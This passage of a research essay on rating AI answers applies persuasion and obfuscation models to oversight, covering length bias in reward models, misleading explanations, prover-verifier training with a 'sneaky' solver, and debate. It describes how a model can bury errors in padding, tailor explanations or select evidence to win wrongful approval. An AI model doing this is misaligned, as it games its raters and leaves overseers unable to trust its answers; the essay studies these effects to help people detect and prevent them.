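Some raters can look beyond the justification, by searching for other sources or writing their own tests. Matysková and Montes model a receiver who gets the sender's information for free and can then buy more from elsewhere. In the approve-or-reject case, the sender's best policy leaves the rater certain that rejected answers are wrong, and exactly h sure of the rest. At h, further investigation is just not worth its cost. For a prior below h,

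highest wrong-approval rate = [p / (1 − p)] × e^(−1/λ)

where λ is now the price of the rater's own investigation.

| Prior | Rater can't investigate | λ = 1 | λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 67% | 25% | 9% |
| 60% | 100% | 55% | 20% |
| 90% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The rater never investigates in this equilibrium, because the sender loses nothing by supplying whatever the rater would have found out. The possibility of investigation is enough to make the sender supply it. A developer therefore shouldn't remove a search tool as useless just because raters rarely use it. But raters would also rarely use the tool if they had stopped caring, and the developer can distinguish the two cases only by measuring the wrong-approval rate.

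Matysková and Montes prove that access to more information never hurts the receiver when there are two states and two actions, but it can in other cases. In their example, the sender and receiver agree on whether an action should be positive or negative, but the receiver reacts more strongly to evidence than the sender would like. The sender blurs its information to prevent extreme reactions. When the receiver can gather its own information more easily, the sender blurs it further to discourage investigation, and the receiver ends up worse off. This could happen with raters who give graded scores, if they mark down small faults more severely than the sender would like.

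The two-state guarantee also assumes that the receiver can buy as much information as they want. Matysková and Montes cite work by Bizzotto, Rüdiger and Vigier on a receiver who can only buy a test of fixed accuracy for a fixed fee. The sender can take advantage of this, and the receiver may then prefer a worse test. A rater who can only run a complete test suite or do nothing is in a similar position, so letting the rater choose among smaller tests is safer.

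### Deciding where the time should go

None of these models converts minutes into entropy, so a developer has to measure how the time allowed affects raters' errors. It can randomly assign time limits, such as two, five and ten minutes, to the expert-marked answers from its audits. Random assignment is necessary because raters who choose their own time take longer over harder answers, which can make extra time look harmful. For each kind of question, the developer then plots wrong approvals and wrong rejections against the time allowed.

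If raters give most of their verdicts just before the deadline, a longer limit may help. If they usually finish early, it won't, and the developer should change the pay or make accuracy count for more.

Extra time is worth most when the prior is close to the approval threshold. Suppose a check could settle the question completely. A rater who would otherwise reject the answer gains pG on average from the check, and one who would otherwise approve it avoids an average loss of (1 − p)L. The value of the check is therefore

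the smaller of pG and (1 − p)L

which is highest at p = L/(G + L), the threshold itself. With G = 1 and L = 3, a complete check is worth 0.75 at a prior of 75%, but only 0.30 at a prior of 30% or 90%.

Suppose an audit gives the following numbers of wrong verdicts per 100 answers, with a threshold of one half:

| Minutes per answer | Questions with a prior of 60% | Questions with a prior of 95% |
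|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 5 |
| 5 | 18 | 4 |
| 10 | 12 | 3 |

Raters who have 1,000 minutes to judge 200 answers, 100 of each kind, reach 22 wrong verdicts if they spend five minutes on every answer. They reach 17 if they spend ten minutes on each answer of the first kind and none on the second.

That allocation approves all five errors in the second group. If those errors were dangerous enough to put the threshold above 95%, the rater would reject these answers unread, and checking them could be the best use of the time. Even when the stakes are low, the developer should give a random sample of the "safe" group full scrutiny, so that training still rewards the AI for keeping that group's accuracy at 95%.

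## Detecting length and complexity that hide errors

A model can raise λ, the effort a rater needs to learn a given amount from an answer, by burying the decisive test result in pages of logs or explaining one simple step at great length. Economists call this obfuscation. Such an answer may contain only true statements and every required item, so checks for invented evidence and missing entries won't catch the obfuscation.

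### When making an answer hard to check pays

In *Strategic Obfuscation*, Linhares and Monte (2025) study a firm that sends no message and chooses only λ, which sets how much effort it takes a consumer to learn about the product. The consumer decides how much to learn and whether to buy, following the same entropy model as the inattentive rater. The firm chooses λ before it knows whether the product is good, so the consumer can't infer quality from the difficulty. Similarly, if an AI model writes in the same laborious style whether it is right or wrong, a rater can't infer from the style whether the answer is correct.

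If the rater would approve an answer without reading it, the sender does best by making it as hard to read as possible, because anything the rater learns can only reduce approvals. If the rater would otherwise reject, making answers effortless to check wins approval for every correct one, but requiring moderate effort can win more approvals.

Suppose 20% of answers are correct, and the rater gains 3 by approving a correct answer and loses 1 by approving a wrong one. The rater should then approve an answer only if the probability that it is correct is at least 25%, just above the 20% prior.

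| Price of attention λ | All answers approved | Correct answers approved | Wrong answers approved | Rater's gain from verdicts per 100 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (free) | 20% | 100% | 0% | 60 |
| 0.5 | 23% | 99% | 4% | 56 |
| 1.5 | 29% | 75% | 17% | 31 |
| 3 | 24% | 46% | 18% | 13 |
| 5 | 13% | 21% | 11% | 4 |
| Above 7.1 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0 |

Approvals peak when λ is about 1.5. Out of 100 answers, the rater then rejects 5 of the 20 correct ones and approves 14 of the 80 wrong ones. Rejecting a correct answer is three times as bad for the rater as approving a wrong one, so a rater who is saving effort takes less care to avoid wrong approvals. At higher values of λ, the rater learns so little that they rely on the prior, under which rejection is the better choice.

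Linhares and Monte prove that the sender does best by making checking moderately hard exactly when the prior is below the threshold and the threshold is below one half. If the prior is below a threshold of one half or more, the sender does best by making checking effortless. In the example, raising the loss for a wrong approval from 1 to 3 would move the threshold to one half. The sender would then stop obfuscating, and the rater's gain would rise from 31 to 60. In Linhares and Monte's own example, a recycling scheme reduces the loss from buying a bad product. Removing the scheme raises the buyer's expected payoff from 0.16 to 0.50, because the seller responds by making the product easy to assess.

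Strict raters are therefore vulnerable to obfuscation mainly when a model is usually right, because the sender's best choice is the highest possible λ when the prior is above the threshold.

Obfuscation is less effective than choosing what information to provide. With full control over the reporting policy, the sender in the example could win approval for 80% of answers instead of 29%. But disclosure rules may not prevent obfuscation. Linhares and Monte point out that a firm required to disclose something can surround it with as much pointless information as it likes. A reporting form should therefore limit what the model can add around the required entries.

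### Truthful reports that take effort to read

A sender who knows the truth can make a report complex only when the news is bad, and a suspicious receiver could then treat complexity as a warning. *Complex Disclosure* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2018) tested whether people behave this way. In each of 30 rounds, a sender saw a secret number from 1 to 10 and had to report it truthfully, but chose how many numbers the report would contain, from 1 to 20. A computer then generated that many whole numbers between −10 and 10 that added up to the secret number. The receiver had 60 seconds to guess the secret number from the report. As in the same researchers' earlier experiment on silence, senders wanted high guesses and receivers wanted accurate ones.

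If complexity creates enough uncertainty, the unraveling argument predicts that every sender with a number above 1 will report it simply. The 294 participants behaved differently:

| Secret number | Reports with 15 or more numbers | Reports with 5 or fewer | Average guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 15% | 2.2 |
| 2 | 72% | 12% | 2.9 |
| 5 | 39% | 34% | 5.2 |
| 8 | 14% | 71% | 7.7 |
| 10 | 9% | 80% | 9.6 |

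When a report contained 20 numbers, the average guess was 4.11 and the average secret number was 3.46. When a report contained one number, the average guess was 7.47 and the average secret number was 7.50. The time limit explains part of the difference, because the computer guessed at random for receivers who ran out of time, which happened with 10% of the 20-number reports. Without those cases, the average guess for the longest reports was still 0.48 too high.

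Receivers learned the secret number and the report's length after every round. Similar feedback had largely stopped people from trusting senders who stayed silent, but here it didn't stop receivers from guessing too high. Receivers improved somewhat, while senders became more selective. Between the first and last ten rounds, the average report of a 1 grew from 14.5 to 16.0 numbers, and the average report of a 10 shrank from 5.8 to 2.5. Receivers' mistakes were about the same size in separate sessions without feedback.

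Jin and colleagues consider two explanations. Receivers may be naive about why senders use complexity or overconfident about their ability to process it. After the game, only 12.6% of participants overestimated the average secret number behind the longest reports. Participants' average estimate was 2.5, below the true 3.6, but their guesses during the game had averaged 4.2. They seem to have understood that complex reports tended to mean low numbers, but not to have applied this when judging individual reports.

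Overconfidence could explain the gap. A receiver who hurriedly adds 20 numbers and gets 7 should suspect a mistake, because senders rarely report a 7 as 20 numbers to add, but a receiver who trusts their arithmetic will guess 7 anyway. Of 160 participants who took a test with four such sums, 34% overestimated their score. In a statistical model of the guesses, adding measured overconfidence improved the fit much more than adding measured naivety.

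The October 2018 working paper by Jin and colleagues says that receivers understand the strategy and attributes its success to overconfidence. The version of *Complex Disclosure* published in 2022 says only that naivety or overconfidence "could" drive the mistakes. The caution is reasonable, because a model in which every receiver was fully naive fitted the guesses almost as well in the 2018 analysis. The main evidence against that model was participants' stated beliefs, which they had no financial incentive to report accurately.

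Telling raters how often long answers are wrong may not be enough. Jin and colleagues gave 70 participants another set of sums and told them how likely each answer was, using the frequencies from the game. When the answer was 1, participants guessed 0.95 too high on average, compared with 1.33 in the game, but the sample was too small to establish a difference. A calculator would have removed the problem, though Jin and colleagues expect overconfident people to undervalue one. Developers should therefore build tools such as search and automatic tests into the rater's screen instead of leaving raters to decide whether they need them.

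### Length bias in training and evaluation

Length is the easiest form of complexity to measure in language models, and researchers noticed its influence early. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) cites a 2020 finding by Stiennon and colleagues that people perceive longer summaries as better. According to *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026), researchers had found by 2023 that reward models could learn to score longer answers higher even when the extra text didn't help. Saito and colleagues (2023) and Dubois and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-4, used as a judge, tended to favour the longer of two comparable answers. On very easy problems, it preferred long answers even when they were wrong.

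Training can exploit a preference for longer answers. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) reports that a standard reinforcement-learning method doubled the average answer length of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens.

Recent measurements of AI judges' preference for longer text disagree. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases*, four AI judges compared summaries of 200 articles. The longer summary won about 74% of the decided comparisons, although winners and losers differed by only 13 to 14 words on average. The summaries varied naturally in content, so the longer ones may have won partly because they covered more. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) measured a length bias below 0.011, close to zero, for all 21 AI judges it tested on MT-Bench, a standard set of chatbot questions. It warns against generalising, because it used one set of instructions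 and one way of measuring length differences.

Developers correct for length in two main ways. Length-controlled scoring, which Dubois and colleagues applied to a benchmark called AlpacaEval, estimates how often an answer would win if both answers were equally long. A simplified version adds a length term to the formula for raters' preferences:

P(judge prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−[q_A − q_B + b(n_A − n_B)])

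Here q is the answer's appeal apart from length, n is its length, and b is the strength of the length preference, estimated from many comparisons. Suppose a model's answers are 100 words longer than competing answers and win 60% of the time. If those 100 words add 0.3 to the exponent, removing the length term lowers the win rate to 53%.

The other approach changes the training reward. The simplest version subtracts a fixed amount for every 100 tokens. *Tackling Length Inflation* instead rescales the reward according to length. With this method, Qwen3-8B's score on Arena-Hard-Auto, a test marked by an AI judge, rose from 77.2 to 92.8, while its answers averaged 1,178 tokens, almost the same as before training. The judge's approval rose substantially without longer answers, but the score doesn't measure whether the judge missed fewer errors.

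Training a reward model to ignore length doesn't always remove the correlation between length and reward. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports correlations of about 0.3 in reward models trained to have no length bias. One attempted correction increased the correlation from 0.37 to 0.44.

### Separating three reasons for a long answer

Longer answers may get more approval because they contain more useful material, because raters take length as a sign of quality, or because length prevents raters from finding errors. Similarly, Aghamolla and Smith (2022) note in *Strategic complexity in disclosure* that company managers sometimes use complex disclosures to obscure information and sometimes to inform investors.

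The right response depends on why longer answers score higher. If the added length is useful detail, a developer should keep it. If raters mistake length for quality, length-controlled scoring can correct their verdicts. If length stops raters from checking an answer, they need more time, better tools or a clearer answer, because adjusting an average score doesn't reveal which answers are wrong.

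*Judging the Judges* (2026) partly separated the causes by deliberately changing answers. In 50 pairs, one answer expanded on the other without adding facts. Three AI judges favoured the padded version, with bias scores of +0.40, +0.44 and +0.24, while Claude slightly favoured the original, at −0.12. In another test, all four judges usually chose a complete answer over one cut short, with accuracy between 88% and 100%. Three of the judges therefore favoured both useful content and padding.

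That experiment had no human raters and didn't measure whether padding hid errors. A developer can test for this with expert-marked answers, half of them correct and half wrong. Each answer needs three versions:

- A concise version that contains the answer and all the evidence needed to judge it.
- A padded version, perhaps three times as long, with the same claims and evidence.
- A cut version, from which some of the evidence is missing.

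A language model can write the padding. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) includes a prompt for adding relevant but redundant sentences without new information. An expert should confirm that the padding has neither corrected the error nor added another. The developer then randomly assigns each rater one version of each answer and a time limit, such as three or ten minutes, and records the time used.

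If long answers win because they contain more, the cut version should lower approval of correct answers, and padding should have no effect. The other two causes show up in how padding affects approval. Suppose raters approve 85% of correct answers and 25% of wrong ones in the concise version, whichever time limit they have. The padded version might then give these results:

| Effect of padding | Approved in 3 minutes | Approved in 10 minutes |
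|---|---|---|
| None | 85% of correct, 25% of wrong | 85% of correct, 25% of wrong |
| Raters take length for quality | 92% of correct, 40% of wrong | 92% of correct, 40% of wrong |
| Length prevents checking | 80% of correct, 45% of wrong | 85% of correct, 25% of wrong |

Raters who mistake length for quality approve longer answers more often, whether or not they are correct, and extra time doesn't help. When raters can't finish checking an answer, they become worse at telling correct answers from wrong ones, but extra time restores their accuracy. Both effects may occur together.

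Percentages can make the first pattern look like the second. In the middle row, approval rises by 15 points for wrong answers but only 7 for correct ones, because approval of correct answers was already close to 100%. The developer should compare the log-odds of approval, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the share approved. On that scale, approval rises by 0.7 for both kinds of answer in the middle row. In the bottom row, with three minutes, it rises by 0.9 for wrong answers and falls by 0.35 for correct ones.

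You can't tell from total approvals whether answers are hard to check. In the example based on Linhares and Monte's model, total approvals rose from 20% to 29% as λ increased, then fell to zero. The gap between the approval rates for correct and wrong answers shrank throughout, from 100 percentage points to 58 at λ = 1.5 and 28 at λ = 3.

The test needs a fairly large sample. With 200 wrong answers in each version, the margin of error for a difference such as 25% versus 45% is about 9 points. The same design can test complexity separately from length by adding a version that is as long as the concise one but harder to follow. For a calculation, that version might scatter the steps or use unexplained symbols.

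### What length controls miss

Controlling for length can fail to detect padding that hides errors. Suppose half the answers are correct, and padding lowers approval of correct answers from 85% to 75% while raising approval of wrong ones from 25% to 35%. Overall approval stays at 55%, so length appears to have no effect. Detecting the ten-point rise in approval of wrong answers requires measuring approval separately for correct and wrong answers.

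Length controls also miss answers that are short but hard to read. Wen and colleagues found that programs became less readable after feedback training, which can happen without the programs getting longer.

A correction can also seem to work overall but fail on individual questions. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) re-examined a published method for removing length bias from reward models. Across pooled answers to all AlpacaEval questions, the method cut the average strength of the correlation between length and reward from 0.316 to 0.037. But among answers to the same question, four of the five reward models now favoured shorter answers, and in three of them this bias was stronger than the original length bias had been in either direction. Training compares answers to the same question, so the pooled figure overstated how well the method worked.

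Penalising length can make errors harder to notice. Lamparth and colleagues trained a small Llama model with no length penalty, a moderate one and a strong one, with four runs for each. The table compares the results for no penalty and the strong penalty.

| | No length penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average answer length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
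| Correct on TriviaQA (open factual questions) | 56% | 41% |
| How well confidence separated right answers from wrong (0.5 is chance) | 0.72 | 0.65 |

Accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change, so a developer who checked only those results and answer length would have called the length penalty a success. Training without the penalty left confidence and factual accuracy at their original levels, which suggests that the penalty caused the changes in both. The model probably dropped expressions of doubt because they add length. Raters then see a short, confident answer that is more likely to be wrong.

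Shorter answers can also be more flattering. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 responses from eight models to people who had described a personal conflict in which Reddit users judged them to be at fault. Responses that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter on average, after accounting for the model and the question. This is a correlation, but it suggests that rewarding short answers could also reward agreement. In their training runs, however, the length penalty had no significant effect on how often the model changed its answer to please the user.

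Shortening an answer may also remove evidence a rater needs. A bare answer to a calculation is quick to read, but the rater has to redo the work to check it. An answer that shows five clear steps is longer but may take less time to check. The effort of checking, λ, can therefore rise as an answer gets shorter.

Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published works on correcting such biases, and none reported enough evidence to show that the correction had succeeded. They also prove that no score calculated only on a fixed set of test answers can distinguish a real success from a bias that has moved elsewhere, even if the score uses the true quality of every answer. After training, the model's own answers may differ from the test set in ways the score can't capture.

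They recommend testing the corrected reward model by using it to train a language model or to pick the best of many answers. The evaluation should use at least two starting models and report changes in accuracy, length, stated confidence and sycophancy. For justifications, it should also report how often timed raters approve wrong answers, since a model can become more accurate while its remaining errors become harder to find.

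A length penalty is safer if it doesn't apply to the material raters need. The developer can give that material its own fields in the reporting form, including the decisive steps, failed tests and any real uncertainty, and penalise only the text outside those fields. The fields need length limits too, or the AI system will pad them instead.

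## Testing whether explanations and opposing arguments help raters

A clear, complete and suitably short justification can still make raters worse at catching errors. To test this, a developer can take answers that experts have marked as correct or wrong and randomly assign raters to see each answer with or without its justification. As in the test for padding, the developer has to analyze correct and wrong answers separately, because higher rater accuracy on the correct answers can hide lower accuracy on the wrong ones.

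In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) asked 80 online workers, 16 in each of five groups, to each judge whether 20 factual claims were true. Other people had written the claims to fool readers. One group saw only the claims. Another also saw a true-or-false verdict with a short explanation from an early version of ChatGPT, whose verdicts were right for 78% of the claims.

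| | Claim only | With the AI's verdict and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments, all claims | 59% | 74% |
| Correct judgments where the AI was right | 61% | 87% |
| Correct judgments where the AI was wrong | 49% | 35% |
| People who reached the AI's wrong verdict | 51% | 65% |

The wrong-approval rate for the AI's verdicts, shown in the last row, rose by 14 percentage points, while average accuracy rose by 15. Per 100 claims, raters who saw the explanations made about 20 more correct judgments where the AI was right and about 3 fewer where it was wrong.

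Whether that is a good exchange depends on the stakes. If people behaved the same way whatever the stakes, the explanations would do net harm once a wrong approval lost more than about 6.6 times what a correct one gained, which corresponds to an approval threshold of 87%.

Someone who knew nothing about the claims and always followed the AI would have been right 78% of the time, slightly more often than the people who read its explanations and decided for themselves. A higher wrong-approval rate therefore doesn't show that people reasoned badly. But the explanations didn't help them tell the AI's errors from its correct verdicts. Many participants wrote that an explanation looked convincing, especially when it quoted the source passages, even where the quotation or the reasoning was wrong. Those who rejected a wrong explanation had most often noticed that it contradicted itself, a clue that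 would be rarer with a more fluent model.

A third group read ten Wikipedia passages instead of an explanation. They scored 73% overall and 54% where the AI was wrong, but took 2.5 minutes per claim, compared with 1.0 minute for the group that read the explanation. People who received both the passages and the explanation took just as long as the third group and scored only 43% where the AI was wrong. These differences are rough estimates because each group had 16 people.

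The table is an imperfect guide to rating because its comparison mixes the effects of the AI's verdict and its explanation. People in the first group saw neither. A rater always sees the answer, so the developer needs to know what the justification adds to it. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) argues more broadly that researchers often validate explanations by abstract properties, such as faithfulness, without asking what the explanation is for.

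### What explanations add to an answer

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) made the cleaner comparison in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* Their 1,626 participants decided whether reviews of beer or books were positive, or answered law-school admission questions. In the main comparison, everyone saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and some also saw an explanation. The explanation was a set of highlighted influential words for the reviews and a short written argument for the admission questions. Each condition had about 100 people.

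In earlier studies that reported that explanations helped, the AI was more accurate than the people it advised, so anything that made people agree with it more often would have raised their accuracy. Bansal and colleagues therefore picked questions on which the AI was about as accurate as people working alone, 84% for reviews and 65% for the admission questions.

The explanations did not significantly improve accuracy. For beer reviews, people were 89% accurate when they saw only the AI's answer and confidence, and 88% accurate when they also saw an explanation of the answer. In the beer and admission tasks, explanations made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and the two effects nearly cancelled out. The explanations in the admission task most closely resemble AI justifications, because one of the researchers wrote an argument for every wrong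 option in the same tone and at the same length as the one for the right option.

The exception was book reviews, where people did about 5% better with the explanation than without it when the AI was wrong. Most of the AI's mistakes on book reviews were easy to spot, and participants learned after every review whether they had been right, so they may have come to trust the AI less. Raters who can recognise a model's errors unaided may not be misled by its explanations, though they also need those explanations least.

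*Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) found the same rise in agreement in a field experiment on a real screening job. In the experiment, 228 evaluators screened 48 early-stage innovations without AI, with an AI recommendation alone, or with a recommendation and a written rationale. Across 3,002 decisions, people with AI were 19% more likely to agree with its recommendation, especially when it recommended rejection. Both AI groups made better decisions than the group without it. The rationales increased agreement further but didn't improve decision quality, and they may have led people to reject more of the unconventional ideas with high potential.

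Close reading might counteract this. *The Narrative AI Advantage* (Lane, 2025), an earlier account of the project, reported that people whose mouse movements showed deeper engagement with the AI's objective reasons for rejection overruled it more often, particularly when it had given a rationale. This correlation may not be causal, because evaluators who already doubted a recommendation may have studied it longer.

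Raters' preferences are a poor guide to which explanations to provide. In an experiment in *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026), participants undervalued explanations even when these complemented what they already knew and made their decisions more accurate.

### Explanations that suit the reader

An explanation may persuade a reader because it appeals to considerations they already care about. Yang, Kagawa and Baba (2026), in *Do User-Aligned Explanations Steer Human Decisions?*, tested this with 167 participants. They first inferred each person's criteria from decisions the person made without AI. They then kept the AI's predictions the same but shifted its explanations in five steps from the criteria the AI had used to the person's own. Participants didn't know about the adjustment until afterwards.

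When people predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, their agreement with the AI rose significantly once its explanation was shifted at least three-quarters of the way toward their own criteria. When they predicted whether someone would want a second date, a shift of one quarter was enough to raise agreement. When they predicted whether a defendant would reoffend, agreement didn't change significantly, but trust and satisfaction rose.

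The adjusted explanations misreported why the AI had made its prediction, so a gain in agreement from them can't reflect better evidence. To find the effect on the wrong-approval rate, a developer would still have to measure how much of the extra agreement was with wrong predictions. The result for defendants matters for testing because a survey of trust would have detected an effect that didn't appear in participants' decisions. Of the participants asked about that task, 95% said that such adjustments should be disclosed.

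Feedback training could produce similar explanations without any inference about individual raters. If most raters in a pool look for the same few features, answers that mention those features will score well.

Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues (2026), in *It Matters How You Say It*, varied the style of advice. Their 98 participants judged 40 claims each and could ask for advice in one of eight styles, including a direct statement of the key fact, a step-by-step explanation, probing questions and deliberately misleading hints. Accuracy rose from 56% before advice to 72% after it. Direct statements and step-by-step explanations helped most, and probing questions didn't help at all. Participants' favourite style reframed the facts around a tangential point, and its effect on accuracy wasn't significant. Confidence rose with every style, including those that didn't improve accuracy.

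Some styles meant to mislead or arouse distrust also raised accuracy. Sabouri and colleagues suggest that spotting bad advice may make people examine the claim harder, but they are cautious about this because 65% of the claims were false. Someone who called every claim false would score 65%, nine points above the participants' starting accuracy, without distinguishing true claims from false ones. Each style also appeared with only the same five claims, so differences between styles may partly be differences between claims. Sabouri and colleagues recommend balancing true and false claims and reporting accuracy separately for each, which a test of justifications also needs.

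### Briefing raters about persuasion

A developer could leave the justifications unchanged and teach raters to recognise persuasive techniques. Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, built a briefing of this kind from 214,646 claims that professional fact-checkers had examined. It describes 13 groups of strategies, such as borrowed authority and appeals to fear, and explains which tend to occur together. It also reminds readers that a claim isn't false just because it uses a persuasive technique.

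In a preregistered experiment, 749 US adults received this full briefing, part of it, a prompt to think about accuracy, or nothing. Each then rated 20 claims for believability on a seven-point scale. The main measure was the gap between the average ratings of true and false claims.

| Full briefing compared with none | Change in the gap | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All claims | +0.23 | Includes zero |
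| Claims on unfamiliar topics | +0.42 | 0.03 to 0.80 |
| Claims on familiar topics | +0.04 | −0.43 to 0.50 |

The average effect wasn't statistically significant, but the briefing seems to have helped where people knew little about the subject, which is when raters depend most on a justification. Belief in true claims didn't fall. The effect is small, though. Also, 15% of people assigned to the strategy briefings dropped out, compared with 8% of the others, so those who stayed may have been more motivated.

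Language models responded much more strongly. The same briefing widened the gap from 0.77 to 2.06 points for GPT-4o-mini, an older, small model role-playing various US adults. The reminder was essential for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Without it, learning the strategies shrank the model's gap from 0.88 to 0.44 on claims for which it reported no factual basis. The gap shrank because the model believed true claims less, which a developer testing only false claims would have missed.

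Guo and colleagues also gave the strategies to a model that wrote false claims. This raised the claims' believability to an unbriefed AI evaluator from 2.68 to 2.94, but briefing the evaluator brought it below 2.68. However, the writer didn't adapt to the briefed evaluator. A model in feedback training would adapt, and could learn to avoid the techniques that briefed raters recognise.

None of the claims in this experiment came with quotations, calculations or other support. Raters of AI answers usually have something they can check, and looking for rhetorical techniques leaves them less time to check it.

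### Training a model to write solutions that can be checked

Another approach trains the model to write justifications that a weaker checker can assess. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) tried this at OpenAI with grade-school mathematics in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*. They wanted a checker that accepts every correct solution from a helpful solver and rejects every wrong solution that any solver of the same kind could write. The second requirement means a wrong-approval rate of zero against the most convincing sender available, which is much stricter than a low rate on the errors the model happens to make.

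In each round of training, a small checker model first learned to tell correct solutions from wrong ones, using problems with known answers. A larger model then earned reward for convincing the checker, with correct solutions in its "helpful" role and wrong solutions in its "sneaky" role. Each later round used a new checker that also trained on the earlier solutions, including the sneaky ones.

To test whether people could follow the results, Kirchner and colleagues gave 75 contractors 45 seconds to judge each solution, using a balanced mix of correct and wrong ones. They collected almost 16,000 judgments and excluded four contractors who did no better than chance.

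A model trained only to get the right answer became very accurate, but its solutions grew long and eventually almost unintelligible, and the contractors judged them more slowly and less accurately. The helpful solver's solutions became more accurate and easier for people to judge with each round. By the end, people could assess them as well as those of the starting model, which had made many more mistakes. The helpful solver was still less accurate than the model trained only for correctness. The researchers call this loss of accuracy a "legibility tax" and suggest that a developer might avoid it by letting one model solve the problem freely and training a second to turn the working into a readable proof.

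The sneaky solver also improved. Its early errors were obvious, while its later ones were confined to a single step, such as mistranslating a word problem into an equation. Contractors became worse at catching them, but this was a pilot in which ten people saw the rounds in order over a month, so fatigue or practice may have affected the results. A developer could use the sneaky solver's realistic wrong answers to audit raters, as long as users have no access to the solver.

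The method failed when the checker was ten thousand times smaller than the solver, and also when the two were the same size. A variant that rewarded solutions for convincing the checker, whether or not they were correct, made checkers somewhat harder to fool but didn't detectably help people in the same pilot. The full method requires known answers during training, and Kirchner and colleagues tested it only on easy problems with fairly standard solutions. Their experiment doesn't show whether it would work in fields without known answers, which is the most important question for rating.

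### When a second sender brings out the truth

No contractor saw both the helpful and the sneaky solver's answers to the same problem. A developer could instead add a critic, a second model that is rewarded whenever the rater rejects an answer. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1986), Milgrom and Roberts showed that such competition can protect even a naive receiver. The receiver reaches the full-information decision if, whenever they would otherwise decide differently, some party prefers that decision and can prove the facts that support it.

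In the earlier testing example, the model ran ten tests and showed three passes, and a rater who mistook these for a random sample approved 99% of wrong programs. Now add a critic that can show the rater any failed test it knows about:

| Results the critic can see | Wrong programs still approved |
|---|---|
| The three passes the model picked | 99% |
| Three of the ten results, drawn at random | 22% |
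| All ten results | 0.6% |

The rater doesn't have to understand how the model selected its evidence, because the critic has a reason to show whatever the model left out. Correct programs have no failed tests, so the critic has no evidence to show against them. This works only if the critic must show hard evidence, since a critic that could simply call a program faulty would do so for every program.

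Gentzkow and Kamenica studied competing senders who publicly choose tests in advance, as in Bayesian persuasion. In the earlier example, a rater with a threshold of one half approved 60 answers with clean solutions, 30 of them correct. Suppose a critic adds a check that proves one correct answer right. Only 29 of the other 59 are correct, so the rater rejects all 59. The model can respond with a check that exposes one wrong answer. That leaves 29 correct out of 58, so the rater approves those 58. The critic can then prove another answer right, and so on. One side can always gain by revealing more until everything is revealed.

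This reasoning holds only if the two sides have opposed interests and each can run any check on the same answers. Two senders who each defend only their own answer don't meet the second condition. Jain and Whitmeyer note that such senders don't reveal everything if the rater can study both without effort.

Suppose each answer has an independent 50% chance of being right. If both senders reveal everything, the rater gets a correct answer 75% of the time. But a sender can win more comparisons by mixing a very few correct answers in with its wrong ones, so that the whole group looks almost certainly wrong instead of certainly wrong. Answers in this group beat any answer that the other sender has revealed to be wrong, and the first sender wins about 62% of comparisons. In equilibrium, both senders make their evidence less informative, and the rater gets a correct answer 67% of the time. Developers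 who collect pairwise comparisons could therefore gain by letting each model criticise the other's answer as well as defend its own.

### Debates and one-sided advice

Researchers have tested opposing arguments mostly with questions about long stories. Two debaters can read the story and quote from it, while the judge sees only their arguments and the quotations. The early results, which Kirchner and colleagues summarise, were mixed. Parrish and colleagues (2022) found that a short debate didn't help people with limited time. Michael and colleagues (2023) found that human judges were right 84% of the time with debate and 74% with "consultancy", in which a single adviser argues for the right answer half the time and for a wrong one the other half.

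Khan and colleagues (2024) used language models as debaters and optimised them only to persuade. Debate raised human judges' accuracy from 60% with no arguments to 88%, and AI judges' accuracy from 48% to 76%. Persuasive debaters helped because one of them always defended the correct answer and had the text to support it.

Rating an AI model's answers differs from these experiments in two ways. The model and its rival may both be wrong, in which case neither debater defends the correct answer. A typical model is also right much more often than a consultant assigned the wrong answer half the time, so its one-sided advice is harder for debate to improve on.

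Si and colleagues showed another group an argument that each claim was true beside an argument that it was false. Compared with the group that saw one-sided explanations, this group was more accurate where the explanation had been wrong (56% versus 35%) but less accurate where it had been right (73% versus 87%). At these rates, two-sided arguments produce more correct judgments only if the AI is right less than 60% of the time. Consultants in the debate experiments are below that level, but ChatGPT, at 78%, was above it. Two-sided arguments would still be better for ChatGPT if approving a wrong verdict were more than about 2.4 times as harmful as rejecting a right one.

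Those arguments also lacked the hard evidence that the theory requires. One false claim was that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third in all-time wins. The argument for it cited Wikipedia as ranking him third, and the argument against it cited Wikipedia as ranking him fifth. A reader without the page couldn't tell which was true. Many participants judged by which side sounded stronger. Others were helped when the model failed to argue for the wrong side at all, which a more capable debater wouldn't do.

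Showing people arguments for two answers also had limited success in experiments by Bansal and colleagues. People were less likely to follow the AI when its confidence was low, but overall accuracy was no better than with an explanation of the AI's answer alone. Bansal and colleagues then showed the second argument only when the AI's confidence was low. This reduced agreement with the AI in those cases, as intended, but still didn't significantly improve accuracy. Doubting the AI's answer helps only if the rater can then work out the right one. In the newer experiment by Sabouri and colleagues, advice that raised competing interpretations of a claim didn't significantly improve accuracy either, and participants found it the hardest style to use.

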